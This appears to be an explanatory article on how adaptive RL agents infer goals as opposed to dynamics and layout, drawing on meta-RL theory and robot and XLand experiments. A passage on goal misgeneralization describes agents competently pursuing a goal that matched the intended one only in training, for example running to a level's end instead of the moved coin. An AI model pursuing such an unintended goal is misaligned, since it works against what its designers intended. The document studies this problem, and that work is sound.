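# Telling goal inference apart from dynamics and layout inference in adaptive agents

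## What is the difference between inferring a goal and inferring one's surroundings?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make high scores more common. Much of this training happens in simulation because designers can change the friction of a floor or the plan of a maze there as often as they like. Agents with some form of memory often learn to adapt to such changes as they act. For example, if a simulated robot arm pushes a heavy object and it barely moves, the arm pushes harder the next time. An agent that has explored a maze once takes the short way through it the second time. Researchers usually describe this as inference, meaning that the agent's memory comes to hold something like an estimate of hidden facts about its current situation.

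Those hidden facts can include which outcome earns reward. An agent may use its experience to work out which outcome is rewarded this time. Or training may have fixed its goal, so that it adjusts to every new floor and maze but always heads for the same thing. Both agents can earn the same scores in training, so telling them apart requires checking what varied in training and what the agent could observe.

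### The decision process and what varies in it

The usual model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states (say, every possible position of a robot and the objects around it) and a set of actions. Transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state, and another distribution gives the probability of each starting state. One run from start to finish is an episode. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on observations, and training searches for one with a high average total reward per episode. When the agent observes only part of the state, such as when a robot can see a box but not weigh it, the best policy may depend on everything the agent has observed so far.

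An agent that trains in many simulations faces a family of these processes. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the family with one extra variable, the context, which changes only between episodes. The context can alter the transition probabilities, the reward function, the starting state and how things look to the agent.

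For questions about goals, it helps to sort these differences into dynamics, layout and goal. Dynamics means how the environment responds to actions, which depends on things like friction, mass, delays and the rules for combining objects. Layout means where the walls, objects and start positions are in a given episode. The goal is the outcome that earns reward in that episode. The formal model has no separate symbol for layout. Walls are part of the transition probabilities, because a step into a wall leaves the agent in place, and start positions are part of the starting distribution.

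A delivery driver has just picked up a hired van in a town she has never visited. She learns the van's dynamics by driving it and finding that the brakes bite late and the steering pulls left. She learns the town's layout by taking wrong turnings. Her goal is the address where she will be paid for delivering the parcel. She may have that address on a job sheet. She may be heading for the railway station out of habit, having delivered to stations in other towns every day for ten years. Or she may have to try doors until somebody pays, or guess from the name of a ward on the label that the parcel belongs at the hospital. We can't tell which of these is true from her skill with the brakes and the one-way streets.

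The difference has an exact form. A belief is a probability distribution over the hidden features of the current episode, and inference means updating it as evidence arrives. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, write w for the hidden task, which may consist of transition probabilities, a reward function or both. After a stretch of experience, the probability of each candidate w is proportional to

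p(w) × p₀(x₀ | w) × ∏ [ P(x′ | x, a, w) × R(r | x, a, x′, w) ]

Here p(w) is how common the task is to begin with, and p₀ is the chance of the starting state x₀ that the agent observed. The product runs over every step so far, and multiplies the chance of the observed transition by the chance of the observed reward r. (R is a probability in this formula, not an amount.)

Suppose w consists of dynamics, layout and goal, and the designers drew the three independently. Dynamics and layout appear only in the factors for the starting state and the transitions, and the goal appears only in the factors for rewards, so the formula separates into two products and no number of transitions changes the belief about the goal. Even after the driver has braked a thousand times and knows the van perfectly, two candidate addresses that began at even odds will still be at even odds. If the right door always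 pays, one unpaid delivery at the first address reduces that address's probability to zero.

This argument depends on the goal being independent of the surroundings. If the firm always sends the van with soft brakes on hospital runs, the feel of the brakes becomes evidence about the destination. A goal cue is anything the agent can observe that indicates which reward applies. The most direct is a reward channel, an input that shows the agent the reward it has just received. Instructions are also goal cues, as is any visible feature that happens to go with one goal.

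Whether a target's location counts as layout or as part of the goal is also a matter of convention. In *RL^2*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained an agent to find a red block in a maze, and kept the maze and the block's position the same over several episodes. An agent that goes straight back to the block has inferred a fact about layout, because "reach the red block" describes the rewarded outcome in every maze. Dark Room, a benchmark described in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has an invisible target. No object marks the spot, so an agent that finds it again has inferred which reward applies. Moving a target can therefore change either the layout or the goal, and papers do not always say which. The benchmark table in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists a change of wind as a change in dynamics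 and a change of target location as a change in reward.

### How an agent with fixed weights can learn

Domain randomization trains an agent across many simulations whose physics, appearance or maps vary at random. It comes from robotics, where simulators never quite match real machines. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review of ways to handle that mismatch, lists textures, lighting, sensor noise, mass, inertia and delays among the things engineers randomize. If the range is broad enough, the real world should look like another sample from it. Engineers usually don't randomize the reward. Kirk and colleagues note that in moving from simulation to reality the context affects dynamics, observations and states "but likely not the reward". The framework in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) explicitly assumes that gravity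 or friction may differ between episodes while the reward function remains fixed. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) defines context more broadly, with some parameters influencing the dynamics and others specifying a task by modifying the reward.

Procedural generation varies maps in the way that domain randomization varies physics. An algorithm builds each level from a random number, called the seed. In Procgen, a widely used set of 16 such video games, the standard protocol trains an agent on 200 levels and tests it on the full range of levels the generator can produce. Within each game, the starting arrangement and appearance vary, but the rule for earning reward stays the same.

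Neither technique forces an agent to infer anything. A robot may settle on a slow, firm push that works tolerably on light and heavy objects alike. Adapting to the particular object takes memory, which allows a network to learn with fixed weights. Weights are the numbers that training sets, and they normally stay frozen afterwards. A recurrent network also has a hidden state, a second list of numbers that it recomputes at every step from the previous hidden state and the newest observation. The same weights can therefore produce different actions in episodes with different histories. A transformer, the type of network used in current language models, gets the same effect by reprocessing the record of recent steps each time. Policies that use either kind of network in this way are called memory-based.

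Meta-reinforcement learning trains such policies on a distribution of tasks so that they learn to adapt quickly to a new one. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) distinguish an outer loop, which changes the weights slowly over many tasks, from an inner loop, which adapts within one task. They note that the tasks commonly share states and actions and differ only in reward, dynamics and starting states. RL², the method of Duan and colleagues, runs the inner loop entirely in the hidden state of a recurrent network. At each step the network receives the latest observation and its previous action and reward, and the hidden state carries over between episodes as long as the task stays the same. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RL² as slow learning in the weights and fast, implicit adaptation in the activations.

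A bandit experiment in the 2016 paper shows that this is learning. The agent chooses repeatedly among several levers, each of which gives a reward with its own unknown probability. The problem has no map or physics, so the agent has only the reward probabilities to learn. With 10 levers and 100 pulls, choosing at random earned an average total reward of 49.9, and the trained network, with its weights frozen, earned 83.5. A close approximation to the mathematically optimal strategy, the Gittins index, earned 82.8. The network fell behind that strategy on the hardest version, with 50 levers and 500 pulls (438.9 against 463.7).

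Improvement of this kind, which uses only memory and leaves the weights unchanged, is now usually called in-context adaptation. Robots have shown it too. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) reported "clear signs of emergent meta-learning" in policies with memory. What the networks compute is less certain. Moeini and colleagues describe the hypothesis that a trained network runs some learning algorithm of its own each time it processes its history. For the early work, they also mention a simpler possibility, that the network recognizes which training task the present one most resembles and acts as if it were that task. They report that since about 2023 agents have handled tasks much further from their training, and nobody has fully explained why.

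The term "task inference" can obscure the distinction between goals and surroundings in this literature, because it covers working out both a table's friction and which lever gives a reward. An agent that succeeds at "adapting to new tasks" may have inferred only its surroundings.

### Four agents that can look alike in training

Agents built quite differently can score equally well if training has only one goal, or if it has several but the instructions, visible markings and rewards always agree on which one applies.

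The fixed-goal agent acquired its goal in training, and nothing in an episode changes that goal. It can still be very good at inferring dynamics and layout. If only the reward function changed between two episodes, the agent would behave exactly as before and collect less reward.

A told-goal agent reads its goal from an explicit input, such as a target position or an instruction. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) gives a very clear example. A robot arm learned in simulation to push a puck to a random spot on a table, with 95 randomized parameters that included masses, friction and damping. The policy computes each action from the current state, a memory of past states and actions, and the target position. It uses the memory to infer the dynamics and gets the goal from the separate target input. Past rewards are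 not an input, so if the reward moved to another spot while the target input stayed the same, the arm would keep pushing the puck to the old spot.

Agents like this are common for a practical reason. When the reward varies, as Kirk and colleagues observe, a single policy often needs some indication of the goal to be able to solve every case, and an explicit input is the easiest indication to provide. Their own example is a self-driving car, which has to work out road surfaces and weather for itself but gets its destination directly. (Of the 55 training environments in their 2021 table, fewer than half vary the reward at all.)

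An agent that infers its goal from the reward channel works like the bandit network: it tries actions and uses the resulting rewards to choose later ones. If the reward changed at the start of a new episode, with the agent's memory cleared, the agent would search until it found the new source of reward and then exploit it. This might fail if the new goal were unlike those it trained on. Beck and colleagues warn that methods such as RL² may generalize poorly outside their training tasks.

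Other agents infer the goal from a cue that is neither a reward nor an explicit statement. In some of the methods that Moeini and colleagues survey, a recording of an expert at work is placed before the agent's own experience, and the network learns to imitate what the recording shows. The driver who reads the name of a hospital ward on her parcel similarly infers her goal from the label. If the reward changed but the recording or label stayed the same, such an agent would still pursue the old goal, because its evidence for that goal would not have changed.

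Changing only the reward therefore identifies only the agent that uses the reward channel. The other agents behave as before, for different reasons, and telling them apart also requires changing the instruction or the cue. A real network may also combine these strategies. A policy could follow its instructions and switch to trial and error when following them stops producing reward.

This distinction matters for the study of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) separates an agent's capabilities from its goals, which roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics and understanding the reward function. The paper's best-known agent was trained to collect a coin at the end of each level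 of a video game, and it kept running to the end when the coin was moved elsewhere. That agent had no memory. One with memory could also adapt to new physics and new maps on its way to the wrong place, and this would not be evidence that it had the right goal. It might also do more harm than a clumsy agent, which risks only accidents, because it would be better at pursuing the wrong goal.

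## When does training give an agent a reason to infer its goal?

Training adjusts an agent to collect more reward per episode on average, so it favours inferring the goal only when doing so raises that average. In a simple environment, one can calculate whether it does, starting from the belief formula that Humplik and colleagues give for a hidden task w. It helps to split w into the goal, g, and the dynamics and layout together, d.

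### What moves the belief about the goal

Adding up the formula over every possible d gives the belief about the goal alone, which is proportional to

p(g) × ∏ R_g(r | x, a, x′) × Σ_d [ p(d | g) × ∏ P_d(x′ | x, a) ]

Here p(g) is how often training produces goal g, and p(d | g) is how often d occurs when the goal is g. R_g is the probability of each observed reward under g. P_d is the probability of each observed transition under d, and it also includes the probability of the starting state.

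If training had only one goal, p(g) is 1 for that goal and 0 for every other. No experience can change this belief, because zero times any likelihood is zero, but the belief about d updates as usual. If training drew g and d independently, the sum on the right is the same for every goal and cancels, so only rewards are evidence about the goal. If g and d were correlated, as with the soft brakes and the hospital runs, the sum is larger for the goals that usually accompanied what the agent has just observed.

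The formula assumes that g and d stay fixed for the whole episode. When the reward changes partway through, old evidence can mislead the agent. Run and Ding (2026) survey this problem in detail in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*.

A belief is only useful if the agent acts on it. One long-standing approach is to treat the belief as part of the agent's state. The delivery driver's state is then "at the crossroads, and 70% sure that the parcel is for the hospital". Researchers call the enlarged problem a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, and it is the subject of Michael Duff's 2002 doctoral thesis *Optimal Learning*. The agent always knows its full state in this problem, because it can work out the belief from what it has already seen. A policy that solves the problem is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy gets more reward on average without being told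 the hidden facts. Such a policy gives up some immediate reward to learn something when the information is expected to increase later reward by more.

### A corridor with two ends

In one example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, five steps from each end. Each move reduces its reward by 0.05. One end gives a reward of 1, and reaching it ends the episode. The agent sees its position and can stop at any time. The rewarded end is on the left in a fraction p ≥ 1/2 of episodes.

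An agent that always walks left and then stops loses 0.25 to move penalties and receives a reward of 1 in a fraction p of episodes, so its average return is p − 0.25. Another agent also goes left first, but walks to the other end if it receives no reward. When the reward is on the left, its return is 0.75. When the reward is on the right, it makes 15 moves, which carry a total penalty of 0.75, so its return is 0.25. Its average return is 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), or 0.5p + 0.25. Goal inference therefore raises the average return by 0.5(1 − p).

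Now suppose the reward is always at the left end, but the two movement keys are swapped in half the episodes. An agent that ignores the swap presses "left" five times and stops. It earns 0.75 when the keys are normal and loses 0.25 when they are swapped, for an average of 0.25. An agent that notices its first step went the wrong way needs seven moves instead of five in swapped episodes, so it earns 0.65 there and averages 0.70 overall.

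| What varies in training | Agent that ignores it | Agent that infers it | Gain from inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying end, on the left in 50% of episodes | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Paying end, on the left in 98% of episodes | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Nothing (the left end always pays) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Movement keys, swapped in 50% of episodes (the left end always pays) | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

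The last row is domain randomization in miniature. Training there gives the agent a strong reason to keep track of the dynamics and no reason at all to keep track of the goal. The second row is nearly as discouraging, even though the goal does vary, because averaging over episodes shrinks the gain along with the frequency of the rarer goal. (Minimax-regret training, which aims to reduce an agent's worst shortfall instead of raising its average, would not discount the rare goal in this way.)

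The corridor can also show what happens when the dynamics are correlated with the goal. Suppose each end holds the reward in half the episodes, and the keys work normally except that the first press sometimes fails, with the usual penalty of 0.05. It fails in 90% of the episodes where the reward is at the right end and in 10% of those where it is at the left. If an agent presses "left" and does not move, the probability that the reward is at the right end becomes 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9, before the agent has been near either end. An agent that tries the other end when the first gives no reward earns 0.675 on average if it heads right after a failed press and left otherwise, but 0.475 if it always starts left. So this training favours an agent that infers its goal from whether the first press fails. If somebody later broke the link between the failed press and the location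 of the reward, the agent would set off the wrong way.

### What has to be true of the training

This arithmetic implies that an agent will learn to infer its goal only if the goal varies in training, and often enough for the gain to matter. The variation need not be deliberate. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, point out that an agent with limited memory, trained on one long stream of data from a single source, keeps returning to the same memory state while the source is in different states. Each return works like the start of a new task. Adaptation can therefore develop even when nobody designed a set of tasks, and designers can't easily control what the agent learns to adapt to.

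The variation also has to change which action is best. Suppose the money is placed at the left or right end at random, but the keys are swapped exactly when it is on the right. Pressing "left" five times then always reaches the money. The designers' goal varies, but an agent can earn the maximum of 0.75 without inferring anything. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) state the general version in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*: if one policy is optimal in every environment the agent might be in, the agent can ignore which one it is in. They also prove that a policy that is optimal in many of the candidate environments, but not all, can do very badly on average.

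An agent can infer its goal only if evidence about the goal reaches it. Ortega and colleagues note that if the reward can't be worked out from the agent's actions and observations, the designers have to supply it as a separate input. The corridor agent can infer its goal without that input, because the episode ends when it gets the reward. If it is at the left end and the episode continues, the left end is not the rewarded one. The end of the episode is a transition that depends on the goal, so the split between P_d and R_g fails here. But if an instruction correctly names the rewarded end in every training episode, the agent gains nothing by checking the instruction against its rewards.

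Finally, the agent needs memory and time. In the corridor, it only needs to remember that it has already tried the left end. Without that memory, it would turn round at the end, take one step back, reach a position that looks the same as it did on the way out, and walk left again. It also needs 15 moves. If episodes lasted only ten moves, or if each move carried a penalty of more than 0.10, an agent that found no reward at the left end could be certain that the reward was at the right end and still have no better option than to stop.

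Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out this trade-off for a bandit with two levers and then trained networks on it. One lever always gives a reward of 0. The other lever's average reward is drawn afresh for each episode from a normal distribution centred on −1, so it is usually but not always the worse choice. The best plan is to try the uncertain lever n times, which loses 1 per try on average, and then stay with whichever lever looks better. The best n is zero when the uncertain lever's average varies so little between episodes that it is almost never worth choosing, or when individual rewards are so noisy that the agent could not learn enough in the time it has. Longer episodes make exploration worthwhile in more settings.

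Lange and Sprekeler's recurrent networks, which received the last action, the last reward and a clock, behaved much as the calculation predicted. In some settings they explored before choosing a lever, and in others they always pulled the safe lever, even in episodes where the other one was better. Near the boundary between these settings, the outcome depended on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, on settings where exploring was slightly better in theory. Some explored, and a distinct group never pulled the uncertain lever.

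A network that always pulls the safe lever is a fixed-goal agent, even though the rewarded choice varied in its training, the variation mattered, the agent saw its rewards, and it had enough memory and time. These conditions are necessary for inference to increase reward, but they do not guarantee that training will find it. When the rewarded end is on the left in 98% of episodes, for example, the gain from inference is 0.01, which could easily be too small for a given training run to pick up.

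### How close trained agents come to the ideal

Ortega and colleagues give good theoretical reasons to expect a network with memory to learn something close to the Bayes-optimal policy when inference clearly improves its score. In training, the designers draw a task at random, let the agent act in it, and score the result without telling the agent which task they drew. Among training episodes that begin with a given history, the tasks appear in the proportions that Bayes' rule assigns them. An agent that does as well as possible on average after that history therefore acts as if it had calculated those proportions, although nobody programmed it to.

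Their simplest illustration is predicting the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely to begin with, the ideal predicted probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so a predictor only needs to remember how many heads and tails it has seen. They trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses, and its memory states, when plotted, formed much the same grid as those of a program that counts heads and tails.

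*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks with known ideal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, and four were bandits with two levers, where the hidden fact is which lever gives more reward. The bandits are the simplest form of goal inference. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from the ideal, and ten training runs converged on the same behaviour. Networks that saw only a short window of recent steps did much worse.

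They also compared the networks' memory states with the ideal agent's by learning to translate each into the other. The ideal agent could stand in for a trained network quite accurately, but the reverse often worked less well, probably because the networks kept distinctions that the ideal agent discards, such as the order in which heads and tails came up. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had memory states that matched the ideal agent's closely, because a large random network tends to give every history its own state. So finding information about the goal in an agent's memory does not show that training put it there or that the agent uses it.

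These tasks lasted 20 steps and involved no map or physics. Mikulik and colleagues say that the result holds when the network can represent the ideal policy and training converges to it, and that either condition could fail in harder tasks. For the networks near Lange and Sprekeler's boundary, training failed to converge to the ideal policy even in a bandit task.

### Too few training environments

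The theory also assumes that the agent meets the same distribution of tasks after training as during it. Ghosh and colleagues study training on only a limited sample of tasks. The agent's experience is then consistent with many different environments, and in a new situation it can't tell which one it is in. They call this problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which part of the state is hidden, and "epistemic" refers to the agent's limited knowledge. The best policy for the new situation usually adapts as evidence comes in, even if the agent could observe the full state of every training environment.

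They demonstrated this with a task in which the agent sees a photograph of clothing and guesses its label. A wrong guess earns a reward of −1 and the agent guesses again at the same image, while a right guess ends the episode. The correct label is the goal, and the image is the cue that identifies it. An agent trained with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to label every training image correctly. When it mislabeled a new image, it kept repeating the same wrong answer. An agent that moved to its next most likely label after each mistake did better on new images but no better on training images. The DQN agent's first guess was always right in training, so it never needed to learn what to do after a wrong one.

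The candidate environments in this argument can differ in their rewards as well as their physics. If every key in training was red, for example, the experience fits "collect keys" and "collect red things" equally well. On this account, the best agent for environments outside training would keep both possibilities open and use the rewards it receives to choose between them. Ordinary training could instead produce an agent committed to either goal.

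Ghosh and colleagues also proposed a remedy called LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizes differences between them. On new levels of four Procgen games, it beat a standard algorithm, PPO, in three and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of the Maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was worse than at the start. Each Procgen game has a fixed reward rule, so LEEP's gains come from handling unfamiliar levels and are weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar goals.

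### What memory has to contain

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (June 2026) prove a theorem in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* about what an agent's memory must hold if the agent performs well. The agent faces several hidden versions of an environment, called domains. Suppose that good policies in two domains pass through the same state, but no action there is right in both. If the agent does nearly as well as possible in both domains, its memory state at that point must, on average, differ between them.

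The proof is short. The agent chooses its action from its memory and its stated goal. If its memory looked the same in both domains, it would choose the same actions in both, and those can't be right in both. The theorem also says how different the memories must be. On a scale from 0 (the same distribution of memory states) to 1 (no overlap), the difference is at least 1 − η₁ − η₂, with one η for each domain:

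η = ε / (ρ × γᵗ × Δ)

Here ε is how far the agent falls short of the best possible score, ρ is the lowest probability that a near-optimal agent reaches the shared state, γᵗ is the discount on rewards t steps away, and Δ is how much a wrong action in the shared state lowers the score. If ρ and γᵗ are both 1, Δ is 0.5 and ε is 0.05, then each η is 0.1 and the memories must differ by at least 0.8.

Their test environment, ForkWorld, resembles the corridor with swapped keys. A passage leads to a fork, the agent is told whether to go to the upper or the lower end, and in half the domains the up and down keys are swapped. An agent without memory succeeded in 19% of episodes, less than the 50% it would have got by guessing and sticking to its guess, because it dithered at the fork. An agent that saw its last few states and actions reached 88%, and two recurrent agents reached 75% and 78%. A recurrent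 agent that was told the domain still reached only 78%, while a memoryless one that was told reached 100%, so the recurrent agents probably fell short partly because they are hard to train.

Yamin and colleagues then used a simple classifier to predict the domain from each agent's internal state at the fork. On the first visit, the classifier did no better than chance because the agent had no evidence yet of which way the keys worked. After an agent had entered one arm and come back, accuracy was 97% to 100% for the agents with memory and stayed at 50% for the one without.

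The hidden factor in this work is always dynamics. The agent is told its goal, and the theorem assumes that rewards work the same way in every domain. The core of the proof does not seem to depend on these conditions, though. If two hidden goals require incompatible actions at the same place, a successful agent should need different memories for them too, provided that something in its history reveals which goal applies. If the goal never varies, the theorem does not require the memory to hold any information about the goal.

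### Rewards that training never produced

The discussion so far covers which behavior earns reward during training, but not what an agent does when it meets a reward that training never produced. Suppose an agent trains in the corridor where the reward is always at the left end, and the reward is then moved to the right end. The agent walks to the left end and the episode doesn't end, which never happened in training. One agent might stop, another might keep pressing "left" against the wall, and a third might turn round and try the other end. All three earned 0.75 in every training episode, so the training scores can't distinguish them.

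Training with a single goal therefore gives an agent no reason to search for another one, but the agent might still do so. Ortega and colleagues note that a network's response to a combination of input and memory state that never occurred in training depends on how the network happens to generalize. How it generalizes depends on its architecture, its starting weights and whatever else it has learned. For instance, an agent that had practised searching in an earlier environment might search here too.

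Varying the goal in training still leaves a difficulty when the agent meets a goal it wasn't trained on. Suppose each end gives a reward half the time in training, and then neither does. Once the agent has tried both, every goal it knows has a probability of zero, and the belief formula no longer gives an answer. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes a related weakness in Bayes-optimal agents, which act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain they were. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that make agents behave differently when they recognize that they lack knowledge, and reports that these changes worked in basic decision-making experiments.

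## What do agents trained under randomized physics or rules learn to infer?

In the corridor with swapped keys, training gave the agent a strong reason to track the dynamics and none to track the goal. Robots that learn in randomized simulations are usually in the same position, because their designers vary the physics and supply the goal as an input. Experiments on these robots, and on one agent in a video-game world with hidden rules, give good evidence of dynamics inference but very little evidence about goal inference, because the stated goal was always the one that earned reward.

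### A robot arm with separate routes for dynamics and goal

The puck-pushing arm that Peng and colleagues built in 2017 runs on a network with two branches. One branch is recurrent. At each step it receives the current state and the arm's previous action, and updates its hidden state. The other has no memory and receives the current state and the target position. Later layers combine the two. Peng and colleagues kept the target out of the recurrent branch because it carries no information about the dynamics. (The memory could still pick up traces of the target, since the arm's past actions depended on it.)

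The arm earned its reward only when the puck was within 7 cm of the target, which rarely happens early in training. Peng and colleagues therefore used hindsight experience replay, which takes a recorded failure, replaces the target with a place the puck did reach, and recalculates the rewards for the new target. The target input and the reward agree even in these rewritten episodes, so the arm never trained on an example in which following the target input lowered its reward.

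Peng and colleagues tested whether memory helped by comparing the recurrent policy with memoryless ones. The recurrent policy did about as well in simulation as a policy that saw the last eight states and actions, and better on the real arm. A policy that saw only the current state could not do the task consistently, even after training on randomized physics. When trained without randomization, it failed on the real arm. They also stuck a packet of chips to the underside of the puck, which reduced its friction with the table, and the recurrent policy succeeded about as often as before.

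These comparisons show that memory helps but leave some doubt about why. The simulated sensors were noisy, and memory can also help a policy by averaging out their readings. Separating that benefit from dynamics inference requires changing the physics while the agent is acting.

### The robot hand

Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI did this with their robot hand in 2019. They trained policies in simulation to turn a block to a given orientation and to solve a Rubik's cube. For the cube, standard software calculates the solution, and the policy receives the moves one at a time as subgoals. Each subgoal is either a flip, which brings a different face to the top, or a quarter turn of the top face. The policy's inputs include noisy readings of the fingertips and the cube, the cube's target orientation and the target angles of its faces. When the hand reaches a subgoal, the next one appears in the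 input.

During training, the hand earned reward for moving closer to the current subgoal, plus 5 for reaching it, and lost 20 for dropping the cube. The policy does not receive rewards as input.

Choosing ranges for randomized physics by hand is laborious, so Akkaya and colleagues automated it with an algorithm called automatic domain randomization. Training begins in a single simulation calibrated to the real hand, so each parameter's range starts as a single value. The algorithm repeatedly picks one parameter, sets it to one end of its range, draws the others at random from their ranges, and counts how many subgoals the policy reaches. It extends the range at that end if the average count is high enough and pulls that end back in if the count is too low. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and the mass of the Rubik's cube from 36 to 158 grams.

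The algorithm varies physics, delays, sensor noise and appearance. The subgoals vary too, but a separate procedure samples them and the policy always receives them as input. Akkaya and colleagues expected this variety to produce adaptation because a network of limited size can't memorize a separate solution for every simulation.

The wider ranges helped on the real hand. After about two weeks of training each, a cube policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 1.8 flips and turns before failing, and one with automatic ranges averaged 3.8. The best policy, which trained for months at a larger scale, averaged 26.8. When sensors inside the cube reported its face angles, this policy completed all 43 steps of a full scramble in two of ten attempts.

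Akkaya and colleagues described what these policies do as meta-learning. Because they trained each policy on only one task, they used the term narrowly to mean "learning about the dynamics of the underlying Markov decision process". The policy updates its belief about P(s′ | s, a) as it observes more transitions, which engineers also call online system identification. Their claim that meta-learning emerged in the hand is therefore about inferring dynamics, not goals.

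### Disturbing the hand's physics and memory

To look for this kind of learning, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials of up to 50 cube flips each and recorded how long each flip took and how often the policy failed at it. The first flip took the longest. The time then fell by about 1.6 seconds and settled at roughly 4 seconds. Failures were also most common early on. The average times include only trials that reached all 50 flips, because otherwise the hardest simulations would have dropped out along the way and the average would have improved even without any learning.

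The flips might get faster only because the cube starts in a random position and sits better in the hand after a few flips. To test this, Akkaya and colleagues also disturbed the trials after the 10th flip and again after the 30th.

In one set of trials, Akkaya and colleagues erased the policy's hidden state without changing the simulation. The flips became much slower, then sped up again. The physics and the cube's position had not changed, so the slowdown came from the loss of memory. But it was much smaller than the delay on the first flip, and the policy still hardly ever failed, which they attribute to the cube already being well placed. Some of the original 1.6-second improvement therefore probably came from the cube's position rather than inference.

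In another set of trials, they redrew all the randomized physical parameters and kept the hidden state. The flips again slowed and then recovered, but failures were more common than after the memory reset. This makes sense if the policy was still acting on information about the old physics in its hidden state.

Akkaya and colleagues also disabled a randomly chosen joint of the hand. Failures jumped and then gradually became rarer, so the policy was learning to work around the broken joint. But it never quite matched its performance in trials where a joint had been broken from the start. They suggest that the hidden state may have "locked-in" some information and become harder to adjust, or that the policy had less practice with the broken joint, by at least ten flips. Erasing the hidden state when the joint breaks would help to decide between these explanations, because the policy should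 do better after the erasure if lock-in was the problem.

These experiments disturb the physics and the memory separately, and each disturbance has the effect expected if the agent infers the dynamics. A small separate network could also decode some physical parameters from the hidden state. Together, these results are strong evidence for dynamics inference.

None of these changes altered the reward. When Akkaya and colleagues resampled the physics, they kept the current goal, and each trial in these experiments used only one kind of subgoal. The target changed after every flip, but the policy read each new target from its input. On the real hand, the policy sometimes turned the wrong face of the cube by accident. The best policies usually turned it back and continued with the original subgoal. An agent that is told its goal should behave this way, since the target in its input had not changed.

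### AdA and its hidden rules

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind describe AdA, an agent that has to infer much more than friction and mass. It acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world of coloured cubes, spheres and pyramids, which it sees through a first-person camera. Each task combines a map with a game that sets a goal, such as holding a black cube. The agent earns reward for every frame in which the goal is met.

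The game also has production rules, which turn some objects into others. For instance, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. These rules are part of the dynamics, and the designers could hide them in three ways:

- They could hide a whole rule, so that the agent knew only that it existed.
- They could hide an object wherever it occurred in the rules.
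- They could hide a rule's condition, so that the agent knew which objects mattered but not whether they had to touch, be near each other or do something else.

The training pool held 25 billion tasks, made from 50,000 maps and 500,000 games. A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and then the world returns to its starting state. An episode consists of repeated trials of the same task (one to six in training), and AdA keeps its memory between them, so it can use what it learned in one trial in the next.

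In one hand-written test task, AdA must hold a black cube in a world that contains none. There are two hidden rules: one creates the cube, and the other destroys the objects needed to make it. With one or two trials, AdA tried combinations and either found the cube or reached a dead end. In later trials, it went straight for the right objects and combined them more efficiently. When AdA had eight trials, its score in the last one was close to that of a copy trained further on the test tasks.

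AdA's score rose with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although humans could solve a few that AdA could not. Adaptation depended on memory design. A plain recurrent network did not adapt in these tasks, but a transformer did, as did a recurrent network that could look back at its stored past states.

Like the hand, AdA receives a description of its goal at every step. Unlike the hand and the arm, it also receives reward as an input, so it has what it would need to infer a goal. But the goal description was accurate in every training task, like the corridor instruction that always named the correct end, so AdA had nothing to gain by checking it.

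An agent also may not use every input it receives. AdA can see how many trials remain in the episode, but its first-trial scores were the same whether the episode had one trial or eight, even though having more trials left is a reason to explore more boldly. Bauer and colleagues say that this may be the best policy for these tasks or a limitation of the training. AdA also receives its past rewards, which it could be using to confirm that a rule worked, to check its goal, or not at all.

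The appendices describe all 58 hand-written tasks, 30 for one player and 28 for two, and none of them hides the goal. The procedure that generated the training tasks hid only parts of the rules. Four of the hand-written tasks come close to the right design. They share the same map, the same goal and the same number of hidden rules, so they look identical at the start, and AdA can tell them apart only by trying things out. A matching set with the same map and rules but different hidden goals would test goal inference. (Some later environments do hide the goal.)

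Such a set would take some care to build, because in XLand the rules are evidence about the goal. The generator picks a goal first, then adds a chain of rules that leads to the objects the goal requires. It also adds dead-end rules, which produce only irrelevant objects. An agent that could see the rules but not the goal could therefore often guess the goal from where the chain ends.

### When AdA went to the wrong cube

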